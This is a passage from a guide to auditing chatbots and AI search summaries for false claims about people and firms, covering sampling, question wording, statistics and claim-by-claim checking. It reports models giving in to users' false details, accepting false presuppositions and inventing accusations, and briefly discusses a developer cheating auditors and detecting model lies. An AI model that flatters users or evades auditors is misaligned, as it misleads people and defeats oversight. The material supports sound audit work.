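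Models also confuse similar names when they answer without search. *FactNet* (2026) asked models factual questions without giving them retrieved text and classified 34% of the wrong answers as confusion between entities, such as related entities with similar names. When an answer based on search merges two people with similar names, the retrieved pages may have introduced the second person, or the model may have already confused the two.

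### Citations that do not support the answer

A link beside a sentence suggests that the linked page supports it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued over an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), the company alleges that the summary contained a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that the cited sources did not support the statement.

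Sometimes the source supports only part of the claim. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. The court ruled against him for failing to register the sale but left the fraud allegations undecided, and he later settled without admitting or denying them. He then sued Google and X over AI output saying a federal court had ruled that he committed fraud or deception. His complaint, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), is that the output overstated real documents. It was accurate to attribute the fraud accusation to the SEC, but apparently wrong to say a court had ruled that he committed fraud.

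*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) measured how well models use a record when they don't have to search for it. The study used sixteen invented firms, each with a set of private facts and a public record covering 18 months. Four models received a firm's complete public record in one prompt, with 128 questions about matters such as its finances, suppliers and hiring. The models had instructions to answer only from the records, mark a question as undetermined if the evidence was insufficient, and quote the exact passage behind each answer. A program then compared the answers with the private facts.

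The table's first column covers answers in which every quotation matched the record word for word, except those the program could not mark as right or wrong. The last two columns come from a separate audit of whether the cited records established the right answers in that group.

| Model | Quote-backed answers that were right | Cited answers with an inexact quotation | Right answers that the citation established | The same, after adding articles that stated some of the facts |
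|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 1% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 3% | 48% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 50% | 21% | 27% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49% | 8% | 30% | 74% |

An exact quotation was therefore weak evidence that an answer had support. In one case, a model answered that a firm was not preparing a funding round and quoted a sentence about the previous year's accounts. Such an answer is often right by luck, since most firms are not raising money at any given time. Al Ameen explains that a model produces the answer and the citation together, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the quotation.

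The figures of 49% to 73% are too low to serve as estimates for ordinary questions about companies. Many of the questions concerned things that firms don't publish, such as a planned takeover, and for 56 of the 128, no system in the study gave a correct answer for any firm. After 64 articles that plainly stated some of the missing facts were added, 62% to 79% of quote-backed answers were right. Questions that the public record cannot settle therefore deserve particular attention from auditors. One example is whether a small firm is under investigation, because firms rarely announce that they are not.

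### Unsupported claims in summaries

Models add unsupported claims even when asked only to summarize one document. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, asks each model to summarize each of more than 7,700 articles without using outside knowledge. Vectara's own detection model then scores every summary, and the company publishes the share that fail.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results from 22 October 2026, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did better than all four at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Progress on other tasks has evidently not carried over to this one.

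These are the rates at which summaries fail, so the share of individual claims that lack support is probably much lower. A summary can also fail because the model added something true that the article did not mention. But the rates were higher for long and complex articles, and court judgments and company filings are often both.

### Telling a bad source from a bad reading

If an answer wrongly calls someone a convict, the product may have repeated a false page or misread a true one. Only the page itself can show which, and by the time anyone checks, it may have changed or a new search may return different results. An auditor should therefore save the following while running the test:

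- the exact question, the date and time, the product and any model name it displays, and the account and location used
- the complete answer, with each citation still attached to the sentence it accompanied
- whether a search ran, and the search queries if the product shows them
- a copy of every page that the product cites or lists as consulted, with its publication date
- the passage in each copy that bears on the claim, and any details that identify its subject, such as a middle name, an age or a town.

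The auditor then looks for the claim in the saved pages. If a page about the right person makes the claim and the court docket or company register contradicts it, the source is bad. If that page was accurate when published, the auditor should record it as outdated and note whether the answer gave the page's date. If the page is about someone else with the same name, or reports an accusation where the answer reports a conviction, the product misread a good source. One answer can contain both kinds of error, so the auditor should label each claim separately.

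If none of the saved pages contains the claim, the model may have made it up or drawn it from training, or the product may have fetched a page that it did not list. The auditor can search the web for the claim, as Volokh did in Battle's case, and can ask the product the same question again with search switched off. If the false claim recurs without search, training alone can produce it. To test separately how the model reads the saved pages, the auditor can paste them into a new chat, still without search. If an accurate page repeatedly leads to the same false claim, the model is misreading it. Each of these follow-up tests needs several attempts.

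## Choosing the names, writing the questions and repeating them

An error rate applies only to the names and questions that produced it. Someone who tests names from news stories about chatbot errors will find many more false answers than someone who tests film stars. A fair test starts with a complete list and draws names from it at random, before anyone has seen an answer.

### Drawing the names

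An audit of firms can take its names from a company register, and a hospital that wants to know how chatbots describe its doctors can take them from its staff directory. Wikidata, the free database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, covers people and organizations around the world and includes dates and occupations for checking answers. But it leaves out most private individuals and small firms.

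Lists of names need cleaning, and many are unbalanced. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), which examines how models label texts about public figures, began with the 1,000 most-viewed articles about people on English Wikipedia. Automatic filters had let through a duo, a dynasty, a mythological figure, a generation label and a legal doctrine. Of the 995 people left, 382 worked in film and television.

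A random draw from a company register has the opposite problem, because nearly every firm on it is obscure. Auditors can handle both cases by grouping the names by popularity and drawing some from each group. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* did this with Chinese Wikipedia. It sorted articles by their average monthly page views over three years into long-tail, medium-popularity and popular groups, with cut-offs at 1,000 and 100,000 views. It then drew 90 entities evenly from the groups, asked models to describe each one, and checked the descriptions against Chinese Wikipedia to learn which kinds of detail models get wrong.

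Other audits would need to adjust the scheme. The same number of views may mean something different on a Wikipedia edition with more readers, and entities with no article need a layer of their own. A three-year average also hides brief fame. If an article gets 30,000 views in the month of its subject's arrest and 100 in each of the other 35 months, it averages 931 a month, which puts it in the lowest group. *When the Text Is Silent* therefore also sorts people by whether public attention was sustained, intermittent or limited to one month. People in the last category deserve particular attention in an audit, because the web may contain reports of their arrest and little else.

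Layers make it necessary to weight the results. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Layer | Share of names on the list | Share of questions people ask | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Medium | 9% | 30% | 8% |
| Popular | 1% | 60% | 1% |

The simple average of the three error rates is 9.7%, but it describes only the auditor's sample. The rate is 18.7% for a typical name on the list and 5.0% for a typical question from the public. A company could publish the 5.0% figure while a small business owner complained about the 18.7% figure, and both would be accurate.

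Random draws also include few namesakes, so the auditor should add a group of people and firms that share a name with a better-known person or firm. The auditor asks about each one with and without an identifying detail, such as a town or profession. An answer that merges two John Smiths is false, but if the question gives only the name, an answer isn't false just because it describes a different John Smith from the one the auditor had in mind.

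Questions about someone known mainly in Tübingen should be asked in German as well as English, because the language can affect the answers. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* includes 500 Chinese and 500 English texts about invented entities, which models had to judge as accurate, false or uncertain. Judging from the published scores, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 22% of the Chinese texts as accurate, but fewer than 1% of the English ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 2% or fewer in both languages, although it answered "uncertain" far more often in English (93%) than in Chinese (45%). The researchers built the two sets separately, so language may not explain the whole difference. The models were also judging finished texts rather than answering questions about a name.

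Invented names are also useful controls in an ordinary audit. If nobody has the name, every biographical detail in the answer is false, and the auditor can tell without checking an outside record. Many made-up names belong to real people, so the auditor should search for each one first. These controls measure how readily a product makes up details, but not how often it gets a real person's history wrong.

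### Wording the questions

The wording affects both what the product is likely to answer and what the result means.

| Type | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Who is X? | What a curious stranger would read, including claims nobody asked about |
| Specific | Has X ever been sued? | Whether the product gets one important fact right |
| Presupposing | Why was X convicted? | Whether it corrects a user who is already mistaken |
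| Suggestive search | X Ltd scam | What a suspicious customer might see, and whether the summary turns complaints into findings |

Open questions come closest to an ordinary first search for a name, but a serious error may appear only when somebody asks about lawsuits. Staufer and Morehouse's browser tool sends models sentence fragments, which don't resemble any of these questions. Fixed questions can also miss what an insider would think to ask. For *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), 193 participants wrote their own questions with guidance from the researchers. The researchers gave up exact control over the wording, but participants could ask about subjects they knew well, where they would notice subtle made-up details. A company's staff could do the same in an audit, as long as the auditor reports their questions separately from the standard ones.

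Questions that contain a false assumption are fair tests because people do ask them, but they are a minority. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a false assumption in about 13%. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 21%, and it may differ for questions about named people. Some benchmarks consist entirely of such questions, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often models err in ordinary use.

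The same researchers found that methods for catching false assumptions also made models reject true ones. In one test of fact-checking, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of false assumptions built from Wikidata facts, but accepted only 76% of the true ones. When the researchers weighted the results to match the 13% share, answering the question directly did better than any of these methods. An auditor who asks why someone was convicted, when that person never was, should therefore also ask about someone who was, because otherwise a product that denies every conviction will get a perfect score.

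Questions can also push more or less hard. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions at five levels. Adapted to a person, the levels might read:

1. Is X a convicted fraudster?
2. I think X has a fraud conviction. Is that right?
3. What evidence led to X's fraud conviction?
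4. Write an article about X's fraud conviction.
5. Write an article proving that X is a convicted fraudster, and cite authoritative sources.

Models that reason before they answer failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims across all levels, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. If a product falsely accuses someone at the first level, almost any user might see the accusation. An accusation that appears only at the fifth level shows that the product will help a user who wants to write a smear. Google has argued in a US libel case that the person suing induced the outputs, so an audit that mixes the levels would be easy to attack.

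### Nudging a model with a false detail

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) presents HAUNT, a test of whether models give in to a user who casually mentions something false. The test covered 1,000 films, 1,000 novels and five models. Each model wrote two true and two false statements about every work, then judged the statements without seeing which it had labelled false. Finally, a user mentioned the model's two false statements as favourite scenes.

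In the judging step, all five models classified at least 91% of their own film statements correctly when they gave a definite answer. When nudged, DeepSeek's model went along with 64.6% of the false film scenes and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 58.7%. GPT-5 went along with 13.3%, Grok 4 with 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 with very few. A true-or-false test alone would not have shown most of this difference.

In a separate trial, the researchers asked twelve models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film. The models confirmed such a scene in 40.9% of films on average, and in 53.3% after the user insisted. When the researchers searched scripts and subtitles, they found the reference in only 11.6%. Claude Opus 4 came close to that rate, confirming the scene in 9.2% of films, but it recognized only 30% of the films that contained the reference, and most of its confirmations were wrong.

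These are 2025 models, tested through developer interfaces on works of fiction. They resisted similar nudges about 162 of the most-cited research papers, so results for one kind of subject may not carry over to another. The method also has no outside record of the truth, so when a model changes its answer, it may have given in to the user, or its original "false" statement may have been true. Auditors testing claims about people can avoid this problem by using details they have already checked. For example, they could say "I enjoyed her time as head of the Leeds office" about someone who never worked in Leeds, which tests the same weakness without accusing her of anything.

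Suggestive search terms have received less study. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared positive, neutral and negative wording in searches about baby care and pregnancy. It measured how often the AI Overview agreed with the web page extract that Google highlighted in the same results. Agreement varied significantly with the type of question but not with the tone. This may not hold for a search like "X Ltd scam", because the word "scam" also changes which pages the search finds. An auditor can also search for "X Ltd reviews" and "X Ltd address" to check whether an accusation appears only when the search includes "scam".

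### Asking the product and logging the answers

The auditor should put these questions to the public product rather than the API. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the two was larger on factual questions than their overall average. On AA-Omniscience, models answered 46.0% of questions correctly through their chat pages and 49.9% through the API. For one version of Gemini, the gap was 9.8 points.

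The gap between API and chat-page behaviour can run in either direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which concerns conversations with delusional or conspiratorial users, GPT-4o behaved worse through the API, but GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the chat page. The same API endpoint also reversed its behaviour within two months. Results are therefore hard to interpret without a date and a version.

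The log should also include records that help trace an error to its source, such as the full answer and copies of the cited pages. Measuring an error rate requires some further details and controls.

| What to log | What to record or keep constant |
|---|---|
| Date and time | Mix the names and question types throughout the test, so that an update does not affect only one group |
| Version | The website or app, and the subscription, as well as the model name |
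| Settings | Turn memory and personal instructions off, and open a new chat for every question |
| Location | The country, network and language setting |
| Search | Whether the setting was on, off or automatic |
| Repeats | The number of the repeat, for every question |
| Missing answers | Refusals, errors and searches that produced no AI Overview |

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) extracted 98,098 claims from 7,583 AI Overviews and compared them with the cited pages. Some of those pages listed school closures, which districts update minute by minute in bad weather, so a mismatch with one of these pages did not prove that the summary was wrong when it was written.

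Wang and colleagues rotated their accounts, used a fresh browser profile for each run, and submitted matching questions to the chat page and API within seconds of each other. They limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services. At that rate, 5,000 answers from one product would take about 100 hours.

### How many names and how many repeats

The calculations here use illustrative error rates. Suppose a product makes a particular false claim about someone in 2% of its answers. The chance of seeing the claim at least once in n independent answers is

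1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which is 64% for 50 answers. An auditor who asks 50 times and finds nothing has therefore missed the claim with a probability of 36%. Reaching a 95% chance of finding it takes 149 answers.

If none of the answers is false, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the error rate. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of getting 300 answers with none false is just under 5%, so such a result puts the 95% upper limit at about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number needed as 299 and traces the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such answers. With 30 names in a layer and one answer about each, none false, the limit is 9.5%.

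All this assumes that the answers are independent, but answers about the same name tend to resemble one another. If a product confuses someone with a convicted namesake, it may do so nearly every time. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-name correlation, ρ. It is 0 if answers about one name are no more alike than answers about different names, and 1 if the answers about each name are either all false or all correct. With m answers per name, the uncertainty grows according to

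design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. Suppose an auditor asks about 100 names 50 times each, finds a 4% error rate, and estimates ρ at 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 5,000 answers are equivalent to about 318 independent ones. The 95% margin of error is about ±2.2 percentage points, whereas treating all the answers as independent would give ±0.5. The table compares ways of allocating the same 5,000 questions.

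| Names × repeats | Design effect | Margin around a 4% rate | Chance of catching a 2% claim about one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 50 | 15.7 | 2.2 points | 64% |
| 500 × 10 | 3.7 | 1.0 point | 18% |
| 1,000 × 5 | 2.2 | 0.8 points | 10% |
| 5,000 × 1 | 1 | 0.5 points | 2% |

An auditor estimating a rate for a whole register should test many names a few times each. A person worried about one accusation needs to test one name many times, preferably on different days, because search results and model versions change.

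The assumed correlation of 0.3 may be too low. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same item ten times, and on one benchmark the correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as one to two independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. Neither paper covers questions about people, but the accuracy and consistency figures that Wang and colleagues published for AA-Omniscience imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 on chat pages. At 0.6, asking about 100 names 50 times each would give a margin of 3.0 points.

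*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites earlier work showing that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate this kind of correlation well, and that the standard corrections understate uncertainty when there are few groups. In a name audit, each name is a group. It is safer to plan for several possible correlations and to use any spare questions to cover more names.

### How much access an audit needs

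An outsider can do all of this without seeing inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what access to a model's internals adds. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the tested model it could see.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Except with the smaller auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model's internals reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. A false-claim rate is also an average over outputs, so the number of questions should matter more than access to internals when auditing chatbots too. This is an inference, because the experiment used small, simple classifiers.

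The auditor's access mattered far more when a developer cheated by returning the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. By analogy, a company that recognized an auditor's accounts and gave them more careful answers might be very hard to catch. As a precaution, auditors can have volunteers ask some of the same questions from their own accounts and compare the results.

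The third task was to detect lies by four language models, where a lie is a false answer to a question that the model otherwise answered correctly. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92 (chance is 0.5), slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access (0.90). But even with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie the auditor had not trained on. Many false statements about people are not lies in this sense, because the model never had the right answer. An auditor with internal access would therefore still have to check the court docket.

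### Testing private people's names

Companies resist giving auditors access partly because it could expose personal information, but testing the public product also raises privacy problems. Each question gives the provider a name, and a question that presupposes wrongdoing also links that name to an accusation. The provider may store the conversation or use it to train models. The answer may contain a real home address, as one about Bernklau did. Wang and colleagues avoided private data and warn that a service's terms may forbid automated questions even for research.

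Volunteers are the best source of names of private individuals, since they can agree to the questions and check the answers. But they are not a random sample, so the model's error rate for them may not apply to everyone in a staff directory. If an audit must include people who have not agreed, the auditor should ask only neutral questions about them and keep the loaded ones for volunteers, invented names and well-documented public events. The auditor should also opt out of training where the product allows it.

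The log can harm the people named in it, because it records false accusations against them. The auditor should store the names separately from the answers, restrict access to both, and publish error rates without identifiable examples unless the people in them agree. Before starting, the auditor should also decide what to do if the product produces a claim that a private person committed a serious crime. Privately sending that person a dated copy of the answer lets them seek a correction without spreading the accusation further.

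## Splitting answers into claims and checking each one

An answer about a person or company usually mixes true and false statements, and a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't identify which are false. Auditors therefore usually split the answer into atomic claims, each containing one fact, and check every claim against an independent record, known as the ground truth. Most versions of this method derive from *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023).

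### The original method

Min and colleagues drew 183 people from Wikidata, ranging from famous to obscure, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. They sent the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by each name, to InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, the only one of the three that searched the web. After discarding refusals, they processed the biographies in three steps:

1. InstructGPT split each biography into short statements of one fact each, and human annotators corrected the list.
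2. Other annotators compared every statement with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person.
3. The researchers calculated the share of supported statements in each biography and averaged these shares for each model.

As a formula:

FActScore = (1/M) × (s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + s_M/n_M)

M is the number of biographies, n is the number of claims in a biography, and s is the number of those claims that Wikipedia supports. Every biography has the same weight, whatever its length. If Wikipedia supports 1 of 2 claims in one biography and 38 of 40 in another, the score is 72.5%, although Wikipedia supports 93% of all the claims.

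InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people most common in training text to 16% for the rarest, which is one reason to group names by popularity. All three systems date from 2022 or early 2023, so the scores are out of date.

Two annotators labelled the same claims for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity. That was good enough to rank systems whose scores were more than ten points apart. But if only 3% of a product's claims are false, disagreement over one claim in ten could make that figure unreliable, so an audit needs a rule for settling disputes, such as asking a third reader.

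Subtracting a FActScore from 100% does not give the rate of false claims, because irrelevant claims also lower the score. According to the published percentages, about 12% of the claims in Perplexity's biographies were unsupported by Wikipedia, and another 16% were irrelevant, often because Perplexity had copied unrelated search results.

### What later methods changed

FActScore doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model could get a perfect score by stating one safe fact. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, SAFE, which checks claims through web search and also measures recall. An answer reaches full recall when it contains a chosen number of supported facts. *FactAlign* (2024) sets that number at 100 and combines recall with the share of supported claims in a single score, F1@100.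 An answer with ten claims, nine of them supported, would score only 16%. A target of 100 makes sense for a broad topic but not for a small firm, since a hundred public facts about it may not exist. Wanner and colleagues also describe VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, and VeriFact, which compares an answer with a reference list of facts.

HalluEntity, the set of labelled ChatGPT biographies that Yeh and colleagues used, marks which words are wrong. They made it by mapping the FActScore labels back onto the text. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is correct and the place is invented. About 42% of the claims in these biographies failed under FActScore, but only 15% of the 18,785 units of text were invented, mainly because neutral words such as "he" and "on" count as correct units. Error rates for words and for claims are therefore not comparable.

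Language models can now split answers into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Splitting also makes checking more accurate. In *CREDENCE* (2026), it raised a checker's accuracy by 0.2 to 25.8 percentage points across five benchmarks, with the largest gain on complex scientific statements. Without splitting, evidence for two true assertions in a sentence can lead a checker to accept the whole sentence even if a third assertion is false. But *CREDENCE* then judges the sentence by the majority of its parts, which could hide the false assertion again, so an audit should keep the verdict on each part.

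### One company profile, claim by claim

Suppose a product gives this answer about Brackwater Joinery Ltd, an invented firm:

> Brackwater Joinery makes furniture in Leeds. Anna Reyes founded the company in 2009, and it has about 40 employees. It fits kitchens for hotels. It bought Fenn Cabinets in 2021, and Tom Hale now runs it. In 2022 a court convicted the company of fraud over a training grant.

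| Claim | Record that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It makes furniture | Line of business in the company register | Supported |
| It operates in Leeds | Business address in the register | Supported |
| It dates from 2009 | Certificate of incorporation | Supported |
| Anna Reyes founded it | Names on the incorporation papers | Supported |
| It has about 40 employees | Latest annual accounts, which give 38 | Supported |
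| It fits kitchens for hotels | A hotel's published list of contractors | Supported |
| It bought Fenn Cabinets | Fenn's ownership filings | Supported |
| The purchase took place in 2021 | Date on the same filings | Supported |
| Tom Hale runs it | Current list of directors, and the firm's own announcement | Supported |
| A court convicted it of fraud in 2022 | Court docket, which names a training provider as the defendant and Brackwater as the firm that reported it | False |

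The answer scores 90%, and its one false claim is a role error that turns the firm that reported a crime into the criminal.

The score also depends on how finely the auditor splits the text. Dividing the last claim into three (a fraud trial took place in 2022, it concerned a training grant, and the court convicted Brackwater) adds two true claims and raises the score to 11 out of 12, or 92%. Merging the two claims about the founding and the two about the purchase instead lowers it to 7 out of 8, or 88%. *ElementCheck* (2026) cites several studies in which how the text was split affected the verdicts. An auditor who compares products should therefore use the same splitting rules for all of them.

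### How much harm a false claim could do

Wanner and colleagues measured how much a crucial error lowers such a score. They took answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o falsify the most important fact in each, for example by changing Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux. On open-ended questions, which included requests for biographies, the average FActScore fell only from 84% to 79%. They propose instead labeling claims by importance and counting the answers that get any vital claim wrong. This share rose from 53% to 74% after the change. But "vital" means vital to the question, so a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime could count as a side issue if it came at the end of a biography. They also acknowledge that nobody has established which facts matter most in a biography.

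Claims can also be rated by how wrong they are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Jason Wang (2026) scored answers from 21 open models on a nine-step scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on 58.6% of questions, but a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were of the worst kind. The finer comparisons between models are sensitive to the number of steps, since the ranking changed almost completely when Wang reduced the scale to five. The scale is also poorly suited to auditing reputations because it doesn't measure harm, so an invented prize and an invented conviction would both score 4.

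A claim's harm depends on whether readers would believe it and what would follow if they did. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) rates rumours about hurricanes and wildfires on each separately. By the same logic, a claim that Brackwater runs an international drug ring would be very harmful if believed, but is hard to believe, while a claim of a conviction over a training grant would be both harmful and plausible.

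Auditors of reputations could write a scale like this one, with examples for the firm being tested:

| Level | If a reader believes the claim | False claim about Brackwater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing much follows | It dates from 2008 |
| 2 | The reader misunderstands the business | Fenn Cabinets owns it |
| 3 | The firm could lose customers, staff or credit | It is insolvent |
| 4 | The reader thinks it committed a crime or comparable wrong | A court convicted it of fraud |

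Counting errors separately at each level of severity is better than combining the levels into one weighted total, because a total can treat many minor errors as equal to one serious error. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24 because these kept its ranking of systems stable. With those weights, 24 wrong founding dates would count as much as one false claim of a criminal conviction, which few company directors would accept. An audit could instead report that 3% of claims were false and that 0.5% of answers contained a false accusation of crime.

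People should assign the levels, and they should not know which product gave the answer. In Wang's study, the average rating of three people had a reliability of 0.85 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.55 for the average of two judge models (language models that do the checking).

### Claims that are hard to label

A claim can be true but misleading. "Police questioned Anna Reyes about the fraud" would be true if they questioned her because she had reported it, but most readers would take her for a suspect. Splitting can also remove a false connection between true claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that explains the population of Tokyo by the height of Mount Fuji. Both facts are correct, but splitting them into separate claims drops the "because". After checking the list, the auditor should reread the whole answer and add any claim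 it implies, such as "Reyes was a suspect".

**Outdated.** The auditor should check each claim against the facts on the date of the answer. If Tom Hale left the company in March and the product's June answer describes him as running it, the claim is false and gets the label "outdated".

**Right about a namesake.** Chiang and Lee asked models to write biographies for names that several people on Wikipedia share, using retrieved Wikipedia passages. Llama-13b-chat gave Dick Hanley the birth date of a swimmer and the death date of an American football figure. Each claim was true of a Dick Hanley, so the biography had a FActScore of 100%. To correct this, they grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, matched each group to a single Wikipedia page, and checked it against that page alone. Annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models:

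| Model | Ordinary FActScore | Score after checking identity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama ranked above Tulu on the first measure and below it on the second. These models are old, but the flaw is in the scoring method and would affect new models too. The summary that merged Jeffery Battle with Jeffrey Leon Battle would also score well on an ordinary FActScore. An auditor can avoid this by adding an identifier, such as a company number or date of birth, to every claim before checking it. *Molecular Facts* (2024) tests an automatic version of this, which adds a place, occupation or period when the name alone is ambiguous.

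A statement is **unverifiable** if it is an opinion that no record can settle, such as "a respected local firm", or a factual claim that the available records don't cover. The auditor should leave opinions out of the false-claim rate and report how many there were, counting accusations such as "a dishonest firm" separately.

A claim can be true even if Wikipedia does not mention it. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, only 13 contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Seven failed because the relevant page did not mention something the annotators expected it to, such as an actress's part in a film. Five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes. It is reasonable to expect a page to mention a star's leading role, but not a minor charity donation, and most small firms have no Wikipedia page at all. An audit therefore needs separate labels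 for claims that a record contradicts and claims that no record settles. If records support 940 of 1,000 factual claims, contradict 25 and leave 35 unsettled, the false-claim rate is between 2.5% and 6%.

Negative claims are particularly hard to settle. A single court document can prove that someone was charged, but to confirm that she was never charged, an auditor would have to search every court that could have heard a case, under every spelling of her name. Some of those records are sealed or not online.

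False accusations raise the same problem, because the auditor has to show that no conviction exists. An accusation that names a court and a year is easy to test if that court's docket is complete. "The company has faced allegations of fraud" is much harder to test because it could refer to any allegation in any country. In such cases, the auditor can report what the search covered, for example "no case against this company number in the English criminal courts from 2009 to 2026". The auditor should report the number of serious accusations without any record behind them separately, since readers may believe them whether or not an auditor can disprove them.

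### When a language model does the checking

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also tested language models as judges. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without reference text, it put the FActScore at 82.1%, almost twice the 42.5% that human annotators had found. When it was given relevant Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 47.6%. The best combination of methods came within two points of the human score for each system. But an accurate overall score doesn't mean the individual verdicts are accurate, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. Such a judge may be good enough to rank products but still too unreliable to show which accusation is false.

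Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when false claims are rare. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 claims are false, and that the judge flags 90% of the false claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the true ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| True claims | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

Only 270 of the 755 flags are right, or about 36%. An auditor who reported the share of flagged claims as the false-claim rate would publish 7.55%, two and a half times the true figure. A standard correction from 1978, by Rogan and Gladen, recovers it:

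true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0255 / 0.85 = 3%

To use the formula, the auditor has to know how often the judge errs, which requires people to check a sample of the claims it has labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty from this sample in the final margin of error. By the paper's variance formula, a sample of 100 false and 200 true claims would leave a margin of about ±3.5 percentage points around the 3%, which is too wide to be useful. Checking 2,000 true claims instead of 200 narrows it to about ±1.3 points. The true claims matter most because most of the claims the judge flags are true. Both calculations assume the claims are independent, so the real margins would be wider, as they are for repeated answers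 about one name.

Small errors in the judge's specificity have large effects on the estimate. If the specificity is 94% but the auditor enters 95%, a flagged rate of 7.55% gives an estimate of 3% instead of 1.8%. A one-point error in sensitivity changes the estimate by less than a tenth of a point. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates measured on a conveniently chosen sample can be wrong if some kinds of item are harder to judge than others. For example, a judge calibrated on birth dates may do much worse on court cases.

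The correction also breaks down when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the result becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the known defect patterns in transaction agents. A report of no defects from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true defect rate.

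An audit of reputations is safer if the judge sorts the claims and people check every one it flags. In the example, they would check 755 claims instead of 10,000 and confirm that 270 are false. They would also need to check a random sample of the 9,245 claims that passed, because 30 of those are false. People should check every accusation of crime, whether or not the judge flags it.

### How accurate and how biased the checkers are

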